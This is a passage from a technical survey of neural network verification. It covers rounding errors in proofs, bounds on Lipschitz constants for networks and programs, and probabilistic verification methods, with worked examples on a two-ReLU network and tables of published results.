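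The 94% comes from benchmarks whose designers choose networks and radii that give verifiers a chance, so it doesn't mean that verifiers can handle 94% of the networks in use. A benchmark also enters the regular track only if at least half of the participants vote for it. The two networks in the vision transformer benchmark, for example, have only two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, because its designers took into account how hard transformers are to verify. The range of properties has grown, however. Version 2.0 of the VNN-LIB file format, released in 2026, can describe several networks, or several runs of one network, in a single query. The older version couldn't describe several runs of one network, so comparisons between two runs had no standard form before.

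### Can rounding errors break a proof?

The one-neuron network $y = \mathrm{relu}(x + 10^8) - 10^8$ shows how rounding can make a proven bound fail. In exact arithmetic, $y = x$ for every $x$ between 0.9 and 1.1, so a verifier can correctly prove that $y \ge 0.5$ on that interval. But near $10^8$, the 32-bit floating-point numbers that networks commonly use are 8 apart, so the computer rounds $x + 10^8$ back to $10^8$ and outputs 0, which violates the bound. A verifier that itself computes with rounded numbers can also get its bounds slightly wrong, and then its claim may be false even in exact arithmetic.

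Such effects have changed competition results. In 2025 the organisers found counterexamples that violated the property on one machine but not on another. When they allowed a tolerance of $10^{-6}$, NNV and nnenum swapped places. The stricter 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to lie exactly inside the perturbation set. If the output misses the required violation by no more than $10^{-4}$, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers don't use that counterexample to count another tool's proof as wrong.

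One remedy is outward rounding, in which the verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that rounding can only widen an interval. In the example, this gives $[0, 8]$ for $y$, which no longer implies $y \ge 0.5$. If the verifier uses the same precision and order of operations as the deployed program, its interval also contains the program's output, because an ordinarily rounded result always lies between the rounded-down and rounded-up results. PyRAT offers floating-point soundness when it runs on an ordinary processor. Xie and Alanwar rechecked most of their certificates with outward rounding, but state that the certificates apply to the network in exact arithmetic, not to a deployed 32-bit version.

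Graphics processors add numbers in varying orders, and the result can depend on the order. A verifier can allow for this by widening each neuron's interval. For a sum of $n$ products $w_i x_i$ in 32-bit arithmetic, the error is at most about $n \cdot 6 \cdot 10^{-8} \cdot \sum |w_i x_i|$, whatever the order. With 1,000 terms, that is 0.006% of the sum of absolute values. A proof therefore usually still holds with the wider intervals, unless its margin is very small.

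Another remedy is to have the verifier output a proof that a separate program can check. For branch and bound, the proof consists of the tree of splits and the multipliers that settle each case. In case 4 of the earlier example, the verifier would only have to output $\beta = 1$. The checker then confirms that $(x_1 + x_2) - (x_1 - x_2) = 2x_2 \le 2$, using exact fractions. It doesn't matter how the verifier found the multiplier, or whether it rounded along the way. The checker is much shorter than the verifier, and can itself be proved correct in a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. This removes the need to trust tens of thousands of lines of optimised code, or code that an AI system wrote. But a proof in exact fractions covers only the mathematical network, so the rounding in the deployed program still needs an error bound.

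VNN-COMP requires tools to submit a counterexample when they report a violation, but it does not yet require such proofs, or any other evidence, when they report a property as proved. Ladner and colleagues describe changing this as a longer-term goal.

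## How is the Lipschitz constant of a fixed network or program bounded?

The verifiers in the previous section examine one perturbation set at a time. A Lipschitz bound covers a whole region of inputs, so a verifier can compute it in advance and then certify each new input with a single run of the network.

### From a margin to a certified radius

Suppose a network outputs a vector of scores $F(x)$, and $L$ is an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant in the $p$-norm. If $y$ is the winning label at $x$, then, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain, no perturbation smaller than

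$$r(x) = \frac{F_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} F_j(x)}{2^{1/q}\,L}, \qquad \frac1p + \frac1q = 1,$$

can change the label. The numerator is the margin, the winner's lead over the runner-up. The factor $2^{1/q}$ is there because the winner can lose points while the runner-up gains them. In the max norm, where a perturbation's size is its largest single change, both scores can move by the full $L$ per unit, so the factor is 2. In the Euclidean norm they share one movement of length $L$, and the factor is $\sqrt2$. With a margin of 3 and $L = 10$, the radius is 0.15 in the max norm and 0.21 in the Euclidean norm.

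A large margin guarantees little robustness unless the network's Lipschitz constant is small. On one CIFAR-10 image, an ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation with a Euclidean norm of about 0.07 was enough to eliminate it. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24.

### Four bounds on one network

The earlier example, $y = \mathrm{relu}(x_1 + x_2) + \mathrm{relu}(x_1 - x_2)$, can be solved exactly when perturbations are measured in the max norm. The Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network is the largest size its gradient can have. For the max norm, that size is the sum of the gradient's absolute entries, because every input can move by the full amount in its worst direction. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the slopes of the two ReLUs, each 0 or 1, the gradient is $(s_1 + s_2,\; s_1 - s_2)$. It is $(2, 0)$ with both ReLUs on, $(1, 1)$ or $(1, -1)$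 with one on, and zero with both off. The absolute entries sum to 2 whenever at least one ReLU is on, so the true constant is 2.

**Product of layer norms.** The method that needs the least computation multiplies the layers' Lipschitz constants. If each input moves by at most $\varepsilon$, then $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ each move by at most $2\varepsilon$. A ReLU never enlarges a change, and the final sum at most doubles it, so the bound is $2 \cdot 1 \cdot 2 = 4$. This is too large because $x_1 + x_2$ can rise by $2\varepsilon$ only if both inputs rise by $\varepsilon$, which leaves $x_1 - x_2$ unchanged.

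**Intervals for the gradient.** Fast-Lip first bounds each ReLU's input over the region. A ReLU that is always on gets slope 1, one that is always off gets 0, and an undecided one gets the interval $[0, 1]$. Fast-Lip then propagates these intervals through the chain rule. If both ReLUs are undecided, the first gradient entry lies in $[0, 2]$ and the second in $[-1, 1]$, so the bound is $2 + 1 = 3$. This bound is loose because the first entry reaches 2 only if the slopes are equal, while the second reaches 1 only if they differ. IBP loses precision in the same way. On the box of radius 0.5 around $(1, 0)$, both ReLUs stay on, and Fast-Lip finds the exact value, 2.

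**Semidefinite programming.** LipSDP, which Fazlyab and co-workers published in 2019, compares two runs of the network. If a ReLU's input differs by $\Delta v$ between the runs, its output differs by some $\Delta r$ between 0 and $\Delta v$, so

$$\Delta r\,(\Delta v - \Delta r) \ge 0.$$

LipSDP multiplies each neuron's inequality by an adjustable non-negative number, adds the results, and searches for the smallest $L$ for which the sum implies $\|\Delta y\| \le L\,\|\Delta x\|$. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) explains that this search is a semidefinite program, a convex problem with a matrix constraint, for which efficient solvers exist.

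LipSDP works with the Euclidean norm. Wang, Prakriya and Jha (2022), in *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness*, give a counterpart for the max norm. In the example, write the slopes as $s_i = (z_0 + z_i)/2$, with $z_0 = 1$ and $z_1, z_2 = \pm 1$. The size of the gradient is then

$$\tfrac12\big(|2z_0 + z_1 + z_2| + |z_1 - z_2|\big),$$

which is at most 2. The relaxation allows the $z$'s to be unit vectors instead of signs. The maximum is then $1 + \sqrt2 \approx 2.41$, which occurs when $z_1$ and $z_2$ are perpendicular and $z_0$ points midway between them.

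For networks with one hidden layer, Wang and colleagues prove that this bound is at most 1.783 times the maximum over all combinations of slopes. That maximum can exceed the true constant because some combinations may never occur. For example, the network $\mathrm{relu}(x) - \mathrm{relu}(-x)$ equals $x$ and has constant 1, but a method that allows both ReLUs to be on together gets 2. A variant called LipSDP-Network was meant to give tighter bounds, but Pauli and co-workers later showed that it is unsound, since its bound can fall below the true constant.

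**Exact computation.** Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, avoid impossible combinations by encoding both the network's forward pass and its gradient computation. Their method, LipMIP, gives each undecided ReLU a binary variable $a$ that must match the sign of the ReLU's input. Multiplying a gradient entry by $a$ either keeps it or sets it to zero, and linear inequalities can express this once the entry has known bounds. A mixed-integer solver then maximises the size of the gradient, which gives 2 in the example. The problem is NP-hard, but a solver stopped early still returns a valid upper bound.

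Automatic differentiation can return the wrong slope at a ReLU's kink. For example, the function $2x - \mathrm{relu}(x) + \mathrm{relu}(-x)$ equals $x$, so its slope is 1 everywhere, but PyTorch computes a slope of 2 at 0 because it sets the ReLU's slope there to 0. Jordan and Dimakis prove that such errors can occur only for a negligible set of weights.

### Published tightness and running times

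Jordan and Dimakis compared the methods on two kinds of small network. The first has three hidden layers of 20 neurons and distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. They bounded its Lipschitz constant on boxes of radius 0.1. They trained the second on synthetic data with ten inputs and bounded its constant over the whole unit cube. The table shows how much each bound exceeded the true constant. LipLP is LipMIP with the 0-or-1 variables allowed to take any value between 0 and 1.

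| Method | Digits: excess | Digits: time | Synthetic: excess | Synthetic: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | 213% | under 0.001 s | 997% | under 0.001 s |
| Fast-Lip | 63% | 0.002 s | 388% | 0.001 s |
| LipSDP | 114% | 20.6 s | 39% | 2.7 s |
| LipLP | 39% | 0.23 s | 362% | 0.03 s |
| LipMIP | 0% | 69 s | 0% | 39 s |

Fast-Lip gives tighter bounds than LipSDP on the small boxes but much looser ones on the cube. This is likely because a small box fixes the sign of many ReLU inputs, which helps Fast-Lip, while LipSDP bounds the global constant and so doesn't benefit from a small region. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the product bound, because Jordan and Dimakis converted it from the Euclidean norm, which loosens it more as the number of inputs grows.

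They also tested CLEVER, which estimates the constant from sampled gradients. On the digit network, its estimate was 37% too low, so a radius computed from it would be 59% too large. Sampled estimates therefore cannot support a sound certificate.

LipSDP's matrix grows with every layer, which has limited it to fairly shallow networks. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) reviews two faster successors. ECLipsE processes the network layer by layer and keeps its memory use independent of depth, while EP-LipSDP restates the problem in terms of eigenvalues without loosening the bound. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) adds a separate slope range for each neuron, so it too can exploit ReLUs whose input keeps the same sign throughout a small region.

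### Networks built to have a small constant

If a network's Lipschitz constant is large, even a tight bound on it gives only a tiny certified radius. Designers therefore build networks in which every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so the product bound for the whole network is also at most 1.

The product bound is usually loose because the direction that one layer stretches most may be one that the next layer shrinks. It can be tight for orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve the length of every vector. The first layer of the two-ReLU network is $\sqrt2$ times an orthogonal matrix, and the network's product bound in the Euclidean norm, $\sqrt2 \cdot \sqrt2 = 2$, is exact.

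Several methods can keep the matrices orthogonal during training. The simplest adds a penalty on $\|W^\top W - I\|^2$ to the loss, but this only brings $W$ close to orthogonal. Another computes $W$ from unrestricted parameters $\theta$ by a formula such as $W = \exp(\theta - \theta^\top)$, which always gives an orthogonal matrix. For two-by-two matrices, this formula gives a rotation, and training adjusts the angle. The formula adds computation to every training step, which has kept most such networks small.

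In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) instead change the optimiser so that each step leads from one orthogonal matrix to another. Steps are small late in training and in large models, so a few terms of the exponential series are enough, and a correction once per epoch removes the accumulated error. The paper also proves that a single-channel convolution preserves all distances only if its kernel has one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or $-1$. Such a convolution just shifts the image, so LipNeXt replaces convolutions with shifts. It also takes the absolute value of some channels instead of using ReLUs, which erase negative values.

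A network with a constant of 1 can still fail to produce useful certificates, because it may give every label nearly the same score. The training loss therefore penalises margins below $\sqrt2\,L\,\varepsilon$, the margin needed to certify a Euclidean radius $\varepsilon$. The table compares LipNeXt with BRONet, a leading design from 2025.

| Dataset | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified, radius 36/255 | Certified, radius 108/255 |
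|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet, 68 million parameters | 81.6% | 70.6% | 42.5% |
| | LipNeXt, 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |
| | LipNeXt, 512 million, extra generated images | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% |
| TinyImageNet | BRONet, 75 million | 41.2% | 29.0% | 12.1% |
| | LipNeXt, 256 million | 45.5% | 35.0% | 18.0% |
| ImageNet | BRONet, 86 million, extra generated images | 52.3% | 40.7% | – |
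| | LipNeXt, 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | – |

A LipNeXt with 2 billion parameters certifies 22.4% of ImageNet test images at the much larger radius of 1, compared with 14.2% for an earlier Lipschitz network.

These figures are not comparable with the box-based accuracies in the previous section, because neither the box nor the Euclidean ball contains the other. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the corners of a box of radius 2/255 are at a Euclidean distance of about 111/255 from its center, outside the ball of radius 36/255. The ball also includes points outside the box, since it allows a single number to change by 36/255.

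Larger networks need more training data. Without generated images, increasing LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters lowered its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which doubling the training set added about 5% certified accuracy. At that rate, each further gain of the same size requires twice as many new images as the last.

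Transformers do not fit this design because attention multiplies the input by itself, so its slope, like that of $x^2$, has no upper limit over all inputs. Modified versions of attention have finite Lipschitz constants, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

An error in $L$ can invalidate every certificate. Many certifiers estimate the norm of a weight matrix by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and measures how much it stretches the vector. For a matrix that doubles one coordinate and leaves the other alone, starting from $(1, 1)$, the first estimate is 1.58. Later estimates approach the true value, 2, from below, so stopping early underestimates the norm and makes the certified radius too large. Tobler and co-workers found exploitable flaws of this general kind when they formally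 verified a certifier for Lipschitz networks. In one demonstration, the original code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at radius 1.58, but attacks found more adversarial examples within that radius than the certificates allowed. Other iterative methods approach the norm from above, so stopping them early is safe.

### Programs with branches and loops

ReLU networks are continuous, but the output of an ordinary program may jump where the program switches from one path to another. *Proving Programs Robust* (Chaudhuri, Gulwani and colleagues, 2011) therefore splits the proof that a program has Lipschitz constant $K$ into two parts: the program is continuous, and each path through the code has slope at most $K$. Continuity rules out jumps between paths, so the output changes at a rate of at most $K$ between any two inputs. The absolute value $|x|$ meets both conditions with $K = 1$. A program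 that returns $x^2$ for positive $x$ and $x$ otherwise is continuous but has no finite $K$, because $x^2$ gets steeper without limit.

For the slopes, the analysis keeps a matrix whose entries bound how strongly each variable depends on each input. Running two pieces of code in sequence multiplies their matrices, as in the chain rule. At a branch, the analysis takes the larger of the two entries in each position. Consider

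```
if x <= y then z := -2*x + y else z := 3*y + x
```

The entries for $z$ are 2 for $x$ and 3 for $y$. Despite these modest slopes, the program has no Lipschitz constant, because at $x = y = 1$ the first branch gives $-1$ and the second gives 4. To prove continuity, the analysis uses an automated theorem prover to check whether both branches agree wherever the condition can switch, which is true for a ReLU but not for this program.

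For the two-ReLU network, the matrices give the same bound as the product of layer norms, 4, because they store only absolute values.

Loops need further rules. If a loop runs at most $M$ times, the analysis can raise the matrix of its body to the power $M$, provided that no non-zero entry is below 1. For Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm on a graph with $N$ edges, this rule gives a bound that grows like $2^N$. A better rule uses the fact that the algorithm adds each edge weight at most once. If each weight changes by at most $\varepsilon$, the total change is at most $N\varepsilon$, so the constant is $N$. Sorting is easier to bound because it moves numbers without doing arithmetic on them, so every path has slope at most 1.

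The tool proved bounds for four sorting algorithms, two shortest-path algorithms, two spanning-tree algorithms and a knapsack solver in under 1.5 seconds each, although some programs first had to be rewritten by hand. It could not handle the Floyd–Warshall algorithm, which also computes shortest paths.

A threshold test has no finite Lipschitz constant. Chaudhuri and colleagues analysed a car's transmission controller that selects third gear if three times the speed is at most a limit, and fourth gear otherwise. Two speeds on either side of the threshold may differ by only $\delta$ while the gears differ by 1, so the ratio $1/\delta$ has no upper bound. A Lipschitz bound can be restricted to inputs away from the threshold. Alternatively, the program can add noise before the test, so that the probability of each gear changes gradually with speed.

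*Smoothness Analysis for Probabilistic Programs with Application to Optimised Variational Inference* (Lee, Rival and Yang, 2022) shows that Chaudhuri and co-authors' continuity analyses from 2010 and 2012 are unsound in several places. The 2011 tool relies on the 2010 analysis. One mistake was to assume that running programs in sequence preserves continuity in each variable separately. The function $xy/(x^2 + y^2)$, set to 0 at the origin, is a counterexample. It is continuous in $x$ for any fixed $y$ and in $y$ for any fixed $x$. But if an earlier command sets both variables to $t$, the result is $\tfrac12$ for every $t \neq 0$ and 0 at $t = 0$. Lee and colleagues consider such errors easy to overlook but not hard to fix.

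### Lipschitz bounds on properties

Sometimes a small change in the data is irrelevant, or only a coarse feature of the output matters. *Abstract Lipschitz Continuity*, from October 2026, covers such cases by comparing properties of inputs and outputs. If $\eta$ extracts the relevant property of an input and $\rho$ that of an output, the condition is

$$d\big(\rho(f(x)),\, \rho(f(x'))\big) \le k \cdot d\big(\eta(x),\, \eta(x')\big).$$

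For example, a file scanner might count how often the byte "a" occurs, as a stand-in for a malicious pattern, and show the user only a range such as 0–9 or 10–19. The input property ignores the order of the bytes. Editing one byte changes the count by at most 1, so the range either stays the same or shifts by 10. Reordering the bytes does not change the result, so the program satisfies the condition with $k = 10$. Although the ranges have thresholds, $k$ is finite because files that differ in more than byte order are at least one edit apart, whereas two speeds can be arbitrarily close.

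Whether any $k$ satisfies the condition depends on the choice of $\eta$. If $\eta$ kept only the length of a file, a file of ten "a"s and a file of ten "b"s would be at distance 0. But their counts, 10 and 0, fall into different ranges, so no $k$ would satisfy the condition. With $k = 0$, the condition requires that no finite change to the input property affect the output property, which implies robustness at every radius.

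Ordinary Lipschitz constants multiply when one program follows another, but this can fail when the constants are defined on properties of the data. Suppose a second program tests whether the exact count is even. Counts of 3 and 8 fall into the same range, so they are equal under the first program's guarantee, but the second program gives different results for them. The new proof rules therefore require the output property of one program to be compatible with the input property of the next. If both properties are the data themselves, the rules reduce to an extended version of Chaudhuri and co-authors' 2012 system.

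### Smoothness of the density that a program defines

A probabilistic program also defines a deterministic function. Given values for all its random draws, it assigns them a weight, the unnormalised density. Lee and colleagues analyse in which draws this density is smooth, for instance differentiable. One of their examples is, in simplified notation,

```
z1 := sample(Normal(0, 5))
z2 := sample(Normal(z1, 3))
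if z2 > 0 then observe 0 from Normal(1, 1)
          else observe 0 from Normal(-2, 1)
```

where the second number in each pair is the variance. The last command multiplies the density by 0.242 if $z_2$ is positive and by 0.054 otherwise. The density is therefore differentiable in $z_1$ but jumps in $z_2$.

This matters for variational inference, which approximates the posterior by a simpler distribution with adjustable parameters. An optimiser tunes these parameters by following a gradient estimated from samples. The pathwise estimator differentiates through the sampled values. Its error is usually small, but it requires differentiability, and a jump can make it wrong even on average. For example, if $z = \theta + \epsilon$ with standard normal noise $\epsilon$, then at $\theta = 0$ the probability that $z > 0$ rises at a rate of 0.40 per unit of $\theta$. The pathwise estimate of this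 rate is always 0, because the test $z > 0$ has slope 0 almost everywhere. The score estimator instead differentiates the log-density of the sampling distribution, so it doesn't need the program's density to be differentiable, but its estimates are much noisier.

Lee and colleagues use their analysis to choose an estimator for each draw, with the pathwise estimator where the density is smooth and the score estimator elsewhere. On 13 example Pyro programs, some containing deep neural networks, the analysis reproduced Pyro's default choices. It also proved that these choices meet the differentiability requirement, which Pyro does not guarantee. The estimates are then correct on average if a further regularity condition holds, which users have to check separately.

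## What can be proved when only the network's input is random?

When a network's inputs follow a known distribution, a verifier can bound the probability that a requirement holds instead of proving it for every input. The network is still fixed, so linear bounds and branch and bound still work. The verifier must also calculate how much probability lies in the regions where these methods succeed.

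Take the two-ReLU network again,

$$y = \mathrm{relu}(x_1 + x_2) + \mathrm{relu}(x_1 - x_2),$$

and draw $x_1$ uniformly between 0 and 2 and $x_2$ uniformly between $-1$ and 1. The requirement $y > 0.5$ fails in the worst case, because the input $(0, 0)$ gives 0. Its probability is easy to work out by hand. Since $x_1$ is never negative, the output is the larger of $2x_1$ and $x_1 + |x_2|$. It is 0.5 or less only if $x_1 \le 0.25$ and $|x_2| \le 0.5 - x_1$. This region has area 3/16, and the whole box has area 4, so the requirement holds with probability $1 - 3/64 = 61/64$, or about 0.953.

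Nobody can draw the unsafe region of a large network this way, so verifiers compute lower and upper bounds on the probability.

### One linear bound for the whole box

On this box, linear bound propagation gives $y \ge 2x_1$, so $y$ exceeds 0.5 whenever $2x_1$ does. Since $2x_1$ exceeds 0.5 with probability 0.875, the requirement holds with at least that probability.

Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PROVEN*, turned this idea into a verifier. They start from a linear lower bound $a \cdot x + d$ on the margin, the correct label's lead over another label, and use

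$$\Pr[\text{margin} > 0] \;\ge\; \Pr[a \cdot x + d > 0].$$

The right-hand side involves only a weighted sum of random numbers. For images, they bound it with Hoeffding's inequality. If the noise in each pixel is independent, symmetric and at most $\varepsilon$ in size, and if the linear bound has a positive value $m$ at the unaltered image, then

$$\Pr[\text{margin} > 0] \;\ge\; 1 - \exp\!\left(-\frac{m^2}{2\,\varepsilon^2\,\|a\|_2^2}\right).$$

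This bound is poor with few inputs, giving 0.25 instead of 0.875 in the two-input example. It improves with many inputs, because independent changes to many pixels mostly cancel. A worst-case verifier has to allow for a drop of $\varepsilon\|a\|_1$, where $\|a\|_1$ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. If 784 pixels have equal weights, this drop is $28\,\varepsilon\|a\|_2$. By Hoeffding's inequality, allowing for a drop of only $4.3\,\varepsilon\|a\|_2$ keeps the failure probability to at most 0.01%.

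This suggests a certified radius more than six times as large, but the measured gains are much smaller. For an MNIST network with two layers of 1,024 neurons, the average radius over ten images rose from 0.0316 for a worst-case guarantee to 0.0556 for a guarantee with 99.99% probability. The gain was 34% with four layers and 11% for a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network. Lowering the required probability to 5% raises the two-layer network's radius only to 0.0582, whereas an unchanged linear bound would have allowed it to grow about thirteenfold. The obstacle must therefore be the linear bound, which gets looser as the box grows.

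Weng and colleagues call the 99.99% a confidence level, but it is a probability over the noise, and their calculation involves no sampling.

For Gaussian noise the weighted sum is also Gaussian, so its distribution has an exact formula, but the linear bounds hold only inside a box, and Gaussian noise can leave any box. Weng and colleagues limit the standard deviation to a third of the box's radius, which keeps each pixel inside with probability 99.7%. But the probability that 784 independent pixels all stay inside is only 12%. The Gaussian results are therefore approximations, and Weng and colleagues label the formulas that way. A sound version would use a wider box and subtract the probability of leaving it.

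### Splitting the input box

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, tighten the probability bounds by cutting the input space into boxes. Their verifier, PV, starts with a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1 and repeats four steps:

1. Select the undecided boxes with the largest probability.
2. Bound the network's output on each of them with CROWN or a similar method.
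3. If the requirement holds everywhere in a box, add the box's probability to the lower bound. If it fails everywhere, subtract the probability from the upper bound.
4. Cut each remaining box in two.

In the example, the boxes with $x_1 > 0.25$ contribute 7/8 to the lower bound. In the remaining strip, the boxes with $|x_2| > 0.5$ contribute another 1/16, which raises the bound to 0.9375. The bound then rises more slowly, because the edge of the unsafe region is diagonal and boxes can only approximate it in steps. If the verifier repeatedly cuts every square on the diagonal into four, the bound rises to 0.945, then 0.949, then 0.951.

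PV uses boxes because their probabilities are easy to compute. If the inputs are independent, a box's probability is a product of one-dimensional probabilities. Correlated Gaussian inputs are a linear function of independent ones, so PV adds that function to the network as a new first layer.

A requirement can also combine several probabilities. Demographic parity, a common fairness criterion, compares how often a network approves applicants from two groups. Suppose PV has bounded the approval rate between 0.42 and 0.45 for a disadvantaged group and between 0.48 and 0.50 for an advantaged one. The ratio of the first rate to the second is then at least $0.42/0.50 = 0.84$, which proves that the network meets a requirement of at least 0.8. If the bounds were too wide to decide this, PV would keep splitting.

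PV took less than a minute on fairness problems that FairSquare, an earlier verifier, could not solve in 15 minutes. On a robustness study of ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, it took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for SpaceScanner. Boetius and colleagues prove that PV is sound and, under mild conditions, complete. One condition is that the quantity being checked must not equal the threshold, since bounds that converge to the threshold from both sides would never show whether the requirement holds. The soundness proof assumes exact arithmetic, so it doesn't cover rounding errors in the box probabilities.

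Cutting boxes in half doesn't account for where the unsafe region lies, so Li and colleagues look for better cuts. They run the network on random inputs, keep mainly those whose outputs are close to the safety limit, and fit a regression tree to them. The tree splits the input space into boxes that tend to follow the unsafe region's boundary, and CROWN then checks each box. A misleading sample can lead to a bad cut but not to a false bound, so the result holds with certainty.

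In their tests on nine ACAS Xu networks with five inputs each, their method left between 1.5% and 7.6% of the probability undecided, compared with 4.6% to 12.0% for ProbStar, which tracks sets of inputs exactly through ReLU networks. Their method was also faster on all nine. Plain bisection of the longest side ran out of time after two hours on every network, but PV chooses its cuts more cleverly, so this result doesn't show how well PV would perform.

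A rocket-landing controller with nine inputs was harder. In four tests, the undecided probability varied from 8% to 65%. At 65%, the probability is only known to lie within a range 65 percentage points wide, which is of little use. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the number of boxes can still explode as inputs are added.

### Splitting at the ReLUs

Cutting every pixel of a 784-pixel image just once would produce $2^{784}$ boxes. *BaB-prob* avoids this by splitting at undecided ReLUs, as α,β-CROWN does. Suppose that the requirement $y > 0.5$ must hold with a probability of at least 0.95. The unsplit bound of 0.875 is too low, so the verifier splits the example at the first ReLU:

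- If $x_1 + x_2 < 0$, the first ReLU outputs 0 and $y \ge x_1 - x_2$. The probability that this case occurs and $x_1 - x_2$ exceeds 0.5 is 7/64.
- If $x_1 + x_2 \ge 0$, the best linear bound is still $2x_1$. The probability that this case occurs and $2x_1$ exceeds 0.5 is 103/128.

Together they give 117/128, or 0.914. The verifier then splits the second case by the sign of $x_1 - x_2$. Both ReLUs are now linear, and the two new cases contribute 47/64 and 7/64. The total is $7/64 + 47/64 + 7/64 = 61/64$. This is the exact probability, and it proves the requirement after two splits. Slanted cuts can follow the diagonal edge, which boxes could only approximate.

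But the probability of a region with slanted sides is much harder to compute than that of a box. The implementation estimates these probabilities by sampling, so its certificates are statistical.

*BaB-prob* has two rules for choosing the next ReLU to split. One works through the network layer by layer, so that the input of the chosen ReLU is always an exact linear function of the network's input. The other estimates which split would most improve the bound on the output. The table gives the share of problems that each method decided within 120 seconds.

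| Networks | Inputs | PROVEN | PV | BaB-prob, layer by layer | BaB-prob, by estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 10% | 92% | 48% | 48% |
| Sentence filters | 30 | 35% | 42% | 99% | 99.8% |
| MNIST, 6 hidden layers of 256 | 784 | 23% | 23% | 100% | 87% |
| MNIST, 10 hidden layers of 1,024 | 784 | 7% | 7% | 57% | 20% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 hidden layers, convolutional | 3,072 | 3% | 0% | 13% | 33% |

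PV does best with five inputs and fails on most images. Splitting at ReLUs extends the range, but large networks remain difficult.

The comparison isn't quite fair to PV, whose bounds hold with certainty. If a statistical certificate is enough, plain sampling is far simpler than splitting at ReLUs. After 180 random inputs without a failure, a verifier can conclude with more than 99.99% confidence that the requirement holds with a probability of at least 0.95. That takes a fraction of a second and works for any network. Splitting at ReLUs would have a clear advantage over plain sampling only if the verifier computed the regions' probabilities with certainty. For Gaussian noise this may be feasible after a few splits, because a region with five linear conditions requires only a five-dimensional integral, however many pixels the image has.

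### Average-case analysis

Some methods approximate how the input distribution moves through the network but do not give guaranteed bounds. In *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation*, Zhang and Wiklicky (2026) divide the space into cells, track each cell's probability from layer to layer, and assume that probability is spread evenly where the cells lose detail. They describe this as an average-case analysis, not a safe one. Their second paper, *Distribution and Clusters Approximations as Abstract Domains in Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation* (2026), also replaces groups of inputs with their centres.

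This can mislead. In the running example, two clusters with centres $(0.5, 0)$ and $(1.5, 0)$ give outputs 1 and 3. Both outputs exceed 0.5, so the estimated probability is 1, but the true probability is 61/64.

*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) searches for the input regions that lead to a given output. Its method, RF-ProVe, builds many decision trees from sampled inputs to describe these regions and gives a probabilistic guarantee.

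### Lipschitz bounds for random pairs

All the methods so far bound the probability of an event in a single run. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, instead introduced the Lipschitz condition for random pairs mentioned in the opening section. For two inputs drawn independently from $D$, it requires

$$\Pr_{x,x' \sim D}\Big[\,\|f(x) - f(x')\| \le k\,\|x - x'\| \;\Big|\; \|x - x'\| \le r\,\Big] \;\ge\; 1 - \varepsilon.$$

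They first called this property probabilistic robustness and later probabilistic Lipschitzness, which distinguishes it from the single-run property. With $\varepsilon = 0$ and no limit on $r$, probabilistic Lipschitzness becomes an ordinary global Lipschitz bound for the inputs that $D$ can produce.

The paper's first algorithm puts two copies of the network side by side and works backwards to find polyhedra that contain every violating pair. It then samples inside the polyhedra to estimate how likely a violation is. The paper does not implement the algorithm, and the number of polyhedra can grow exponentially with the number of outputs.

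Mangal and colleagues replaced it with PROLIP, an analysis that requires no sampling. PROLIP works on programs written in pcat (probabilistic conditional affine transformations), their toy language from the opening section. Pcat has no loops and no command for conditioning on data, and every random draw comes from a standard normal distribution.

Every program that PROLIP analyses has the same three steps: sample $z$, run a generator $g$, and run the classifier $f$. The generator is a network trained to turn random numbers into realistic images. Its output for random $z$ defines the distribution $D$. Here is a version with one number in place of an image:

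```
z := sample(Normal(0, 1))
x := 0.5*z + 0.5
y := x + 4*max(0, x - 1.5)
```

The second line is the generator and the third is the network under analysis. The network has slope 1 below $x = 1.5$ and slope 5 above it, so its global Lipschitz constant is 5.

PROLIP takes a box $Z$ of values for $z$, say from $-2$ to 2, and proceeds as follows:

1. It propagates intervals through $g$ to get a box that contains every $x$ the generator can produce from $Z$. In the example, $x$ lies between $-0.5$ and 1.5.
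2. It computes an interval for every partial derivative of $f$ on that box, using a version of Fast-Lip adapted to programs. At an undecided branch, it keeps an interval that covers the results of both sides. Here the ReLU is always off, so the derivative is 1.
3. It takes the largest absolute value in each interval and computes the norm of the resulting matrix. This is an upper bound $k_U$ on the Lipschitz constant, here 1.
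4. It computes the length of the diagonal of the box for $x$, which limits how far apart two such inputs can be, and the probability that two independent draws of $z$ both fall in $Z$. A single draw falls between $-2$ and 2 with probability 0.954, so for two draws it is 0.911.

The soundness theorem states that, for two independent runs,

$$\Pr\big[\,z, z' \in Z \;\text{ and }\; \|y - y'\| \le k_U\,\|x - x'\|\,\big] \;\ge\; \Pr[z \in Z]^2.$$

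In the example, the probability that a random pair satisfies the Lipschitz bound with constant 1 is therefore at least 0.911, although the global constant is 5.

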